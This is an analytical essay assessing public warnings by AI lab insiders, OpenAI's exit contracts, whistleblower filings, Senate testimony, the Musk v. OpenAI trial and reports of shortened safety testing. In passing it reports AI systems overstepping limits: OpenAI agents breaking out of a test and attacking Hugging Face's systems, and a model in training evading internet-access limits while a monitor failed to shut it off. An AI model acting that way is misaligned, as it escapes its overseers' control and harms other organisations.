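### Four unlike exits in one week

In February 2026 several people left AI labs within days of each other. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) covered the departures together under a headline that continues "Warning 'The World Is in Peril'", though only one of the people leaving had written those words.

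Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, wrote in a resignation letter dated 9 February that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He described no decision in which Anthropic had set its values aside, though the remark could be a serious criticism of the company. Entrepreneur calls the letter cryptic and says that he didn't specify why he was leaving.

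Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned through a guest essay in The New York Times titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." She objected to advertising in ChatGPT. Users tell the chatbot about their health, relationships and careers, and she argued that an advertising business built on those conversations would have an incentive to influence people in ways nobody yet understands. She thought the company might already be weakening its principles to keep users engaged. A reporter could investigate these claims about the product by examining how OpenAI selects advertisements and which measures of engagement it sets as targets.

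Two co-founders of xAI also quit that week, within 24 hours of each other. Entrepreneur gives no reason for either exit, but concludes that the departures "spotlight the growing tension" between researchers worried about safety and executives who want revenue. That description fits Hitzig's essay reasonably well and, on a loose reading, Sharma's letter, but nothing in the article connects it to the xAI founders.

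Scripps News covered the same week but did not mention the founders. It included the backlash against explicit and antisemitic output from Grok, xAI's chatbot, which concerned a product rather than a resignation. It introduced Hitzig and Sharma as researchers "tasked with building safety guardrails", but described Hitzig's own job only as "researcher". OpenAI did not respond to Scripps News, and neither article has a reply from Anthropic.

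The departures may have had a common cause, since all three companies were under commercial pressure and people at one lab read what people at another write when they leave. But neither outlet reports how many people leave in an ordinary week, so readers can't tell whether four departures in one week amount to a wave.

### What Coxon wrote

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 reached far more people than any of these. Coxon was a 27-year-old British mathematician who worked on pretraining, not on a safety team. Pretraining is the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities.

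Coxon wrote in a thread of seven posts on X that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. The sentence that spread furthest described the views of those building AI, who he said "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". The English text is in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

News outlets changed this sentence in different ways. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, weakened it to say that "some" people working on AI believed that it could threaten human life. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ translated the whole thread under the headline *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, "blood-curdling AI confession", and kept the belief but omitted who held it. The opening summary of *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* (2026), in the Austrian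 newspaper Kleine Zeitung, left out the belief as well and gave Coxon's message as simply that AI could wipe us out by 2030. This last change matters most because Coxon was well placed to know what colleagues believed but much less able to know whether they were right.

Coxon's criticism of Anthropic was also narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc pointed out that Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate given the competitive pressure on them, not fake. Coxon had left OpenAI for Anthropic because of the latter's reputation for safety, and he told the Wall Street Journal that he had found its efforts sincere, according to *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* on the Greek site Reporter.gr. But he had come to think that no company could responsibly build AI beyond human level without government intervention or a coordinated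 slowdown.

According to a Fortune headline, Coxon "fails to answer the most essential question", namely what to do (Forlini, 2026, in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*). This is unfair, because in his thread he supported agreements between American labs on how fast to proceed, said that avoiding a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, and urged researchers to demand different conditions. He did not explain how a ban would work, but it is hardly reasonable to expect that in seven posts.

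Critics also questioned Coxon's experience. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, put his time at Anthropic at about six weeks or at most a few months. Kleine Zeitung, citing the Washington Post, says he joined in May, which would mean he stayed about four months. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, gives both a July start and a four-month stay, which cannot both be right. Coxon's own phrase, three years "at both OpenAI and Anthropic", is accurate but easy to misread as three years at each. A few months is a short time to judge a company's culture. The short stay matters less to his claim about what people in the industry believe, since he spent most of his three years at OpenAI.

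### Colleagues who agreed in public

The content of the warning was familiar. *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (Garfinkle, 2026) carries the subheading "What's new isn't the message". The new development, as Nolan reported the next morning, was that people still employed at Anthropic confirmed part of the warning under their own names.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger believed the company was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

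What Hubinger and Marks said is better evidence than another resignation would have been. Someone who has just quit may want to justify the decision, but they had to go back to work with the people they were describing, at a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public. The head of alignment science's admission that Anthropic has no plan for its hardest safety problem is also more concrete than any probability estimate, because Anthropic could refute it by publishing the plan.

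A few colleagues can't speak for "the people building AI", and Marks gives no numbers for his claim about seniority. More than 1,300 employees across the leading labs had signed a letter that July calling for tools to slow AI development. This suggests concern was widespread, though someone can support such tools without expecting extinction.

Some readers learned late that colleagues agreed with Coxon. The copy of the AP report that MPR News published that afternoon covered only his resignation and his worries. A fuller version with nearly the same headline, AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026), adds that two current employees agreed with him and that sceptics see such warnings as a way to make AI products seem all-powerful.

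Neither company had replied to AP in either version. According to paddo, Anthropic later told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". As paddo points out, Amodei agreed more about the danger than the remedy, because his proposal for pacing AI development did not involve halting it.

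Another Fortune headline asked why this moment "broke the internet" when others didn't (Lichtenberg, 2026, in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). By paddo's count, Coxon's first post had 169 million views within days, against about 6 million for Leike's resignation and 1 million for Sharma's. paddo credits the colleagues' replies, which is plausible, but their effect is hard to separate from other possible causes. For example, the public had a recent example of what Coxon feared, because in July OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

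The launch was also well prepared. Kleine Zeitung reports that Coxon told CNN he had revised the thread several times with a friend and hoped it would go "a bit viral". He said he had asked only about ten people to share it. Sceptics cited by paddo say the Wall Street Journal's interview appeared 18 minutes before the thread. Supporters of faster AI development saw an organised plan. Coxon answered that he decided to leave on his own and only then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, the Greek site Newsit reports in *Τζέικομπ Κόξον*. Giving a newspaper advance notice is ordinary practice and doesn't make a claim less true, but it makes the size of the audience poor evidence of spontaneous alarm.

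### Robinson's essay

By the time David Robinson left OpenAI that autumn, resigning in public had become routine. Gizmodo opened its report on Caitlin Kalinowski's exit by saying it "probably will not shock you" to hear of another one. Robinson wrote at the start of his essay for The Atlantic that resigning in public had become "something of a cliché", and said he was joining a "parade of former colleagues". NPR introduced him as "the latest" tech employee to quit over AI safety (Simon, 2026, in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

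Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and oversaw them for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He also helped draft the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules on dangerous capabilities. He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards when problems emerge, which he argued guarantees some failures. He wanted the kind of redundancy found in nuclear power and aviation, where no single mistake should cause a disaster.

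Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026) has a longer headline in which Robinson "exits company after failed kill switch and July HuggingFace hack", which makes the two incidents look like the cause of his resignation. His essay uses them as examples of what the method leads to. According to *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, in the Israeli newspaper Globes, the "kill switch" failed when a model in training got around limits on its internet access and the monitoring system alerted staff but did not automatically shut the model off as it should have. OpenAI had already disclosed both incidents, so Robinson's best evidence was public, and he added an insider's explanation for it.

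Lack of time was part of Robinson's explanation for leaving. *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, an article on the Romanian site Playtech.ro citing Business Insider, says he considered staying to fight for changes, but his team was so busy with current projects that it had little time for anything fundamental. It also says he hired a public relations firm to handle the attention and insisted that the decision to speak was entirely his own.

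OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, Mint reports in *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. It added that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI had paused some training that summer, but those pauses followed incidents, which is consistent with Robinson's description of a company that reacts to problems after they appear.

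### Fears and findings

Critics object that such coverage presents personal fears as if they were findings. Hubinger's 10 percent is an estimate, but a headline that repeats it can make it look like a measurement. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change, according to Kleine Zeitung. The number was also not new. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 percent when the question was about losing control of AI. However, those estimates had no time limit as Nolan reports them, while Hubinger's was for the next ten years.

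Tenbarge and Serazio go further and suspect that fear is good for business. They have a point about the companies, since warning that a product could end the world also makes it sound powerful, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares. The argument is weaker for the people who leave. Coxon resigned before his first shares vested, by paddo's account, and suggested a ban that would have cost both companies dearly. He also denied that the fear was a "marketing stunt" and said that many executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private. If companies were exaggerating the danger to sell products, one would expect executives to sound more alarmed in the press than in private.

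Defenders of the coverage reply that insiders know things outsiders cannot. This is clearly true of what colleagues say to each other and how a company makes decisions, but less clearly true of what AI can do. Brundage wrote in 2024 that there wasn't "a large gap" between the capabilities inside labs and those available to the public. The gap may have grown since then. OpenAI told reporters in September 2026 that it was training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Even so, knowing about an unreleased model only slightly helps someone judge whether AI will eventually kill everyone.

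In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026), Josh Marshall describes looking for a witness he could trust, someone who had seen a lab from inside but did not come from the circles most worried about extinction. Robinson came close, because he had joined OpenAI sceptical of both the enthusiasts and the doomsayers, and after three years there he could not dismiss the warnings. Marshall finds this somewhat reassuring, but notes that it is hard to work somewhere for three years without absorbing its assumptions, which could have made Robinson less independent.

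A reporter can avoid much of this argument by looking for claims that don't depend on trusting the person who makes them. The researchers who resigned made several such claims, some much easier to check than others.

| Who | Claim | What could confirm or refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | About 14 of 30 AGI safety staff had left OpenAI | Staff lists for 2024, including new hires |
| Brundage | OpenAI's publishing limits had become too much for him | Drafts he submitted and the company's comments on them |
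| Campbell | OpenAI had no place for her kind of policy research | Job descriptions and publications after the team closed |
| Sharma | Values often failed to govern actions at Anthropic | Nothing, unless he names a decision |
| Hitzig | Pressure to maximise engagement may be eroding OpenAI's principles | Internal targets for ChatGPT and its advertising |
| Coxon | Executives express more fear in private than in the press | Internal messages, or testimony from colleagues |
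| Robinson | A monitor failed to stop a model automatically | OpenAI's own account, which confirms it |

The companies hold most of the evidence in the right-hand column. Colleagues partly confirmed Coxon's claim, and OpenAI had already published what Robinson needed. To check Kokotajlo's and Brundage's claims, a journalist would need either the company's cooperation or a leak.

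## Exit contracts, open letters, complaints and testimony

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, obtained OpenAI's leaked exit contracts, which helped explain why so few former employees were talking about the company. Over the next two years insiders put their claims in an open letter, a complaint to the US securities regulator, testimony to the Senate and evidence in a federal court. Lying generally carried more legal risk in the later statements than in the earlier ones. An oath deters witnesses from lying, but they may still sincerely believe something they were in no position to know.

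### The threat to vested equity

On 17 May, the day Jan Leike explained his resignation, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) described an exit agreement that OpenAI gave departing staff. Its non-disparagement clause barred them for life from criticising the company, and they could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many people, that stake was probably worth millions of dollars.

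It isn't unusual for a company to buy a former employee's silence. In McKenzie's podcast interview *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*, Piper said that offering severance pay in return for silence would not have caused such a stir. OpenAI was instead threatening to take back pay for work people had already done.

Piper wrote that she had seen the agreement but did not publish it, so readers at first had to trust her. Her one named witness, Daniel Kokotajlo, had confirmed publicly that he gave up a large sum by leaving without signing. After publication, OpenAI said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." Both accounts could have been true if Kokotajlo believed a threat that OpenAI never carried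 out.

Sam Altman confirmed on X the next day that the exit documents had included a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He apologised for it and wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

### Who signed the documents

Piper published key documents in a second Vox report on 22 May. Former employees had provided some of them, and the leak ran to hundreds of pages. She told McKenzie that she had also reviewed emails between employees and human resources. The most useful emails came from people who had refused to discuss the agreement by phone and insisted that OpenAI answer in writing.

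Vox does not describe a formal test of whether the papers were genuine. But Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had already confirmed the provision, Kwon in a message to staff that also leaked. OpenAI did not call any document a forgery in its replies to Vox. Readers could read the wording themselves, which they cannot do with most anonymous claims about AI labs.

| Document | What it provided | Who signed it |
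|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | Staff must sign a release within 60 days to keep vested equity | Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
| Non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreement | Staff keep their vested equity in return for silence | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
| Incorporation documents of the company that handles staff equity | OpenAI may cancel the vested equity of people it dismisses, and decides who may sell | Altman, on 10 April 2023 |

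Altman signed the incorporation documents, but his signature doesn't prove that he read the clauses about equity. Chief executives sign a lot of legal paperwork that other people have drafted. Piper wrote that the documents "complicate" the executives' claim of ignorance and that it was hard to understand how they could have signed without realising. Gizmodo went further, saying that the documents "suggest Altman did know". Either way, he was responsible for what he signed. Only something like an email in which he discussed the clause would show that his denial was false. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge, Kwon apologised but did not answer the question.

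Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier. If so, some people at OpenAI knew about the problem in April, but the company apologised only after Vox had published. Kwon had signed the letter that contained the threat, though he accepted blame for how long it took to notice the provision.

The emails show that OpenAI staff were still pressuring departing employees to sign that spring. In two cases Vox reviewed, people had seven days to sign. When one asked for more time to find a lawyer, staff replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". They told another that refusing could affect their equity and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, one of four employment law experts Piper consulted, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

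Altman's assurance that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity was also narrower than it sounds. Because OpenAI was a private company, its staff could normally sell their equity only in tender offers, which were sales that the company organised. When one former employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and said he would be excluded from future sales. He would still have owned the equity but might never have been able to sell it. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. It did not promise to disregard a refusal to sign.

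Piper's podcast account is less precise than her articles. She told McKenzie that every former employee she had spoken to from the last seven or eight years described the threat to equity, which would put it well before Kwon's date of 2019. The published documents are a better source for the date.

### The release of former staff

OpenAI told former employees in a 23 May memo, which CNBC saw, that it had not cancelled and would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. The company also removed the clause from its standard exit papers and said it was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only now.

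The release excluded people whose non-disparagement terms were mutual, meaning OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Departing executives who negotiate their own terms are presumably the most likely to have such a deal, and they may also know the most. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says in its first sentence that the release covered "a majority" of past employees, but its headline does not mention this limit.

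It was hard to find out who remained bound, because people could break the agreement just by saying it existed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post published afterwards, notes that few people had publicly confirmed their release. The title refers to "warrant canaries", notices in which companies state that they have never had to hand client data to the authorities. If the notice disappears, readers can guess that the company has had to do so. Similarly, it is informative when a former employee says "I am free to criticise OpenAI", though one who says nothing may be bound by a contract or may just have nothing to add.

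### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that confidentiality agreements kept staff from speaking out. They argued that whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal activity, and many of AI's risks were not yet regulated.

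Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name and six anonymously. The anonymous signatories included all four current OpenAI employees, which fits the letter's claim that staff feared retaliation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab to sign by name. Nanda had previously worked at Anthropic, which seems to be why The Decoder listed Anthropic among the companies whose employees were issuing the warning.

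They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. No company would make or enforce an agreement that bars criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. Each company would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. Companies would support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protected trade secrets.
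4. They would not retaliate against staff who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

The fourth principle is the most contentious. The signatories accepted that employees should use an adequate internal process first, but wanted them to be free to go public as long as no such process existed. This leaves employees to judge whether the process is adequate, and a company could reasonably worry that someone would use the principle to justify leaking technical secrets.

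The letter is fairly weak evidence about conditions inside the labs. Readers can check who the seven named signatories are, but must trust that the other six exist and work where they claim to. No one signed under oath. The signatories also describe no particular incident, so a company has little to refute. Their best evidence for the first demand was OpenAI's exit contract, which Vox had already published. Endorsements from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell make the letter more credible on the risks of AI but add no inside knowledge of OpenAI.

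The Decoder noted that by then OpenAI had an anonymous integrity hotline and a new safety committee, on which Altman sat. A hotline run by the company would meet only part of the second demand, because the signatories also wanted a way to raise concerns with regulators and an independent body.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

In a letter dated 1 July 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked Gary Gensler, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to investigate OpenAI. The SEC enforces rules against agreements that discourage employees or investors from reporting concerns to regulators. The Washington Post revealed the letter's existence in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024).

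Piper had shown that former staff could not criticise OpenAI in public. The whistleblowers alleged that the company's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements could also have led to penalties for people who took concerns to the government, which would be more serious because the law protects those reports.

The letter was clearly genuine. Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave a copy to the Associated Press and said that legally protected whistleblowers had supplied it, according to AP's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The law firm KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) loosely calls the leaked document a "complaint", whereas the Post and AP describe a letter that refers to a separate formal complaint. KKC also stated as fact that the agreements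 were illegal. The Post more accurately attributed that claim to the whistleblowers, since no court or regulator had ruled on it.

Knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime, so these whistleblowers took a legal risk that the people who signed the open letter did not. Readers still couldn't tell who the whistleblowers were, how many there were or what they had seen. The contracts matter more than the whistleblowers' credibility, because a lawyer could read the contracts and see whether they exempted reports to the government. Vox had published several versions of the exit documents, but not the employment agreements.

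OpenAI and the SEC did not immediately respond to AP. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to request the updated agreements and to ask how many times employees had sought OpenAI's permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. The question about permission was well chosen because any records of such requests would show how the rules worked in practice, whatever the contracts said. OpenAI's promise in May to remove non-disparagement clauses only partly met the request for the updated agreements.

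### Testimony to the Senate

Insiders first made their claims under oath on 17 September 2024, before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) records that the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, swore in four witnesses. None was there to reply for OpenAI, though two had previously been at the company. William Saunders had worked there for three years, most recently on the Superalignment team, and Helen Toner had been on the board that dismissed Altman.

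Saunders's most specific claim concerned security. He wrote in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's systems would have allowed him "or hundreds of other engineers" to bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He could know this first-hand, at least about his own access, and he would have risked prosecution by inventing it. He gave no dates and did not say anyone had stolen a model. OpenAI's access records could confirm or refute the claim, but outsiders cannot see them.

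Saunders's other claims are harder to assess. He testified that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in testing for dangerous abilities, but his statement gives no example. He also said that the Superalignment team's leaders and many of its key researchers resigned after struggling to get resources. He had seen the team from inside, but he left in February, three months before its leaders did, so he must have learned their final reasons for leaving from other people or the press. His estimate that someone could plausibly build AGI in as little as three years was a forecast, so giving it under oath did not make it more reliable.

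Saunders told the senators that OpenAI "will say that they are improving," but that he and others who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time.

Toner talked to the senators mostly about the industry. She said that many people inside the leading companies take seriously the possibility of building AGI soon, while outsiders tend to dismiss it as science fiction or marketing. In her sworn opening statement, she gave her views on policy but mentioned Altman's dismissal only as "the widely covered events of last November" and did not say what the board had known.

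The Right to Warn letter and the hearing are not independent evidence, because Saunders signed the letter and attached its text to his testimony. Russell, who endorsed the letter, later appeared as an expert witness in court. A small group of people used several channels, so a reader who counts each channel as a new source will overestimate how many insiders came forward.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and gave it $38 million. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had enriched themselves by turning it into a profit-seeking company, with help from Microsoft. OpenAI and Microsoft answered that Musk had supported a for-profit arm and was suing because he had failed to take control of OpenAI and wanted to hurt a competitor of his company, xAI. *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (Delouya,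 Gold and Maruf, 2026) describes both positions.

Court evidence has two advantages over a Senate hearing: each side can make the other hand over documents, and opposing lawyers can question witnesses. But even genuine documents can mislead when quoted selectively. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), published before the trial, OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking from Brockman's private journal and printed a longer record of remarks Musk had made in 2017. According to Musk's filing, he had wanted OpenAI to stay "essentially philanthropic", but the longer record included comments about turning it into a corporation. OpenAI had its own reasons for choosing that passage, but printing it let readers compare the two versions.

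Former employees also submitted a brief in the case. A brief is a written argument to the judge, and lawyers do not cross-examine the people who submit it, so as evidence it is more like the Right to Warn letter than testimony.

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Safety came up mainly because Musk's lawyers wanted to show that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. They paid Russell $5,000 an hour to testify as an expert. He described dangers ranging from job losses to psychosis among chatbot users, which may have taught the jurors something about AI but not about how OpenAI had behaved.

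Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, to testify about safety work at the company, Piedmont Exedra reports. She was more specific under oath than she had been when she left in 2024. She testified that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model, according to NeuronFeed. She also said that OpenAI had been "very research-focused" when she joined and had become more like a product company.

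The statement about India is the more valuable of the two because it concerns a particular model, country and procedure. The dates of the release and the board's review would show whether it is true. Microsoft was also a defendant, so its lawyers had good reason to challenge a false account. But Campbell may have heard about the episode from colleagues, and because the release was Microsoft's, the episode doesn't by itself show that OpenAI chose to skip the review.

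Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified about Altman's honesty in a sworn video deposition. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, relays a report in The Verge that Altman had told Murati the legal department had cleared a new model to bypass the company's internal safety board. A lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, and she said no.

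Murati could testify directly to what Altman told her. Her "no" is a statement of what she believed, and it would be perjury only if she didn't believe it. Establishing what the lawyers had decided would require their testimony or a record of their advice. Still, a senior executive who has to answer under oath about a conversation she took part in is a much stronger source than anonymous colleagues describing the same culture to a magazine.

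Altman took the stand on 12 May. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that he rejected the charge of trying to "steal a charity" and found it "difficult to even wrap my head around that framing". He argued that OpenAI needed a for-profit structure to raise enough money. This responded to Musk's lawsuit but left open whether Altman had misled Murati about a safety review.

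The jury rejected Musk's claims, Tabios (2026) reported on 19 May in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. This was a clear win for OpenAI, but the jurors could have believed all of Campbell's and Murati's testimony and still found that Musk had no case.

### Why the board dismissed Altman

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Many people came to believe that safety was the reason. Fortune (2025) wrote that the dismissal was first attributed to concerns about his leadership and his communication with the board, "particularly regarding AI safety". It added that, according to later reports, executives including Murati and Ilya Sutskever had questioned whether he was suited to the job. Both later gave depositions in Musk's case, Sutskever in 2025.

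Toner had given her explanation for Altman's firing in an interview in May 2024. Her most quoted line, which appears in the headline of *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), was that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". She was not under oath and, as a director who had helped remove Altman, had reason to defend the decision.

Shivon Zilis, another former director, later supported part of this under oath. She testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis is hardly neutral, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. Toner wasn't neutral either, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if one of them had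 sided with Altman. A record of what OpenAI told its directors before the release would be better evidence.

Murati testified that Altman was at times deceptive, set executives against one another and told different people opposite things, which supports the board's complaint about candour. But she also said that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed directors for a fuller justification for removing him. She feared that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Murati now runs a competing AI company, so she might gain from damaging Altman's reputation, but that would not explain why she volunteered that she had wanted to keep him.

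These accounts support the board's original explanation better than the claim that it fired Altman over safety. The two explanations overlap, because directors can't oversee the safety of a product if nobody tells them about its release, and Altman's alleged statement to Murati concerned a safety review. But even if Altman misled colleagues about safety procedures, the board may have fired him for another reason, and the jury did not have to decide why it did.

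## Reports that safety testing was cut short

The Deployment Safety Board mentioned at the Musk trial is one of several checks a model should pass before launch. Staff and outside experts measure the model's abilities and red-team it, then a group inside the company reads the results and advises on whether to release it. The possible harms range from help with weapons of mass destruction to a chatbot so badly designed that it damages people's mental health, according to Fortune's (2025) description of the remit of OpenAI's safety panel.

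The number of days a company spends on safety testing is a poor measure of how well it tests. A computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, while a biologist trying to get dangerous instructions out of it may need weeks. The company may also have tested a nearly identical version earlier. Reporters write about days because outsiders rarely see the tests themselves, but testers know when they received the model and the launch date is public.

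Shorter testing isn't necessarily worse testing, and even bad testing breaks a promise only if the company had promised something better.

### One week for GPT-4o

On 12 July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week. Three anonymous people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry because OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said, according to the Sun Journal's reprint of the article.

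The Post cited no test records or internal messages, but a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which was responsible for the tests, confirmed its main figure. He said that the tests took place within one week and that the timing had been "squeezed". He too spoke anonymously. Because the critics and the company agree on the one-week figure, it is one of the better established facts in this coverage.

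They disagree about whether a week was enough. The representative said it was, and OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. According to the representative, his team began practice runs a few weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities so that testing could start as soon as the final model arrived. These preparations cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. He had also agreed with Mira Murati and other leaders in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

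The article reports that OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing began, but this plan makes the invitation less troubling. With a tested version in reserve, the company could plan a party without assuming that the newer one would pass, though many employees expected it to. However, the Post's only source for the plan was the representative, who was defending his own team's work.

A more worrying detail is that the preparedness team warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. The group receives a scorecard of a model's risks and advises the leadership. Practice runs can speed up the tests, but they help much less with interpreting an unexpected result. The representative conceded that this was "just not the best way to do it".

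The week of testing for GPT-4o was shorter than some staff wanted, but the Post's report doesn't show that it was shorter than before. The Post gave no figure for an earlier model, and OpenAI hardly had a usual testing period to compare it with, since GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework.

The two former employees the Post quoted by name add little about GPT-4o. William Saunders described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date, but he had resigned in February, months before the launch. Jan Leike's remark about "shiny products" concerned safety culture in general. In a letter to Sam Altman that August, two members of Congress put both quotations right after a sentence about concerns that employees had raised after a product's release, with GPT-4o as the example (Warren and Trahan, 2024). A reader could easily conclude that Saunders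 still worked at OpenAI during that launch.

### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI had recently given staff and other groups only days to evaluate its models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", a current tester said.

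The eight sources, a stronger basis than three, also said that the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI devoted fewer resources and less time to reducing the risks it found. Some researchers said it no longer tested rigorously for help with biological weapons. *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, Borgmann's short personal summary of the Financial Times report, adds that OpenAI often tested earlier versions rather than the final model. If so, this matters more than the number of days spent testing, because further training can change how a model behaves, and the results may then describe a model the public never uses. It would also be easier to check, as long as the system card states which version each test covered.

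The comparison with GPT-4 is harsh because GPT-4 was a large step up from its predecessor, while a company that releases several models a year, each built on the last, can reuse its tests and what it learned from them. It also makes the change look more recent than it was. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reports that OpenAI used to allow months and "now gives just days", but the company had already cut testing to a week for GPT-4o in May 2024.

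The two reports together are more damaging to OpenAI than either is alone. In July 2024, Held told the Post that the company had committed to allowing more time in future, and the representative recalled his team saying, "Let's not do it again." Nine months later, the Financial Times's sources described testing periods of a week or less as common. OpenAI could reply that the reports covered different testing, since the Post's week included only the tests for catastrophic risks, but periods of a few days would still be hard to reconcile with its commitment to allow more time.

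OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, so shorter testing periods were sufficient. When another journalist asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, which sets rules for testing but can't show how long anyone tested a particular model.

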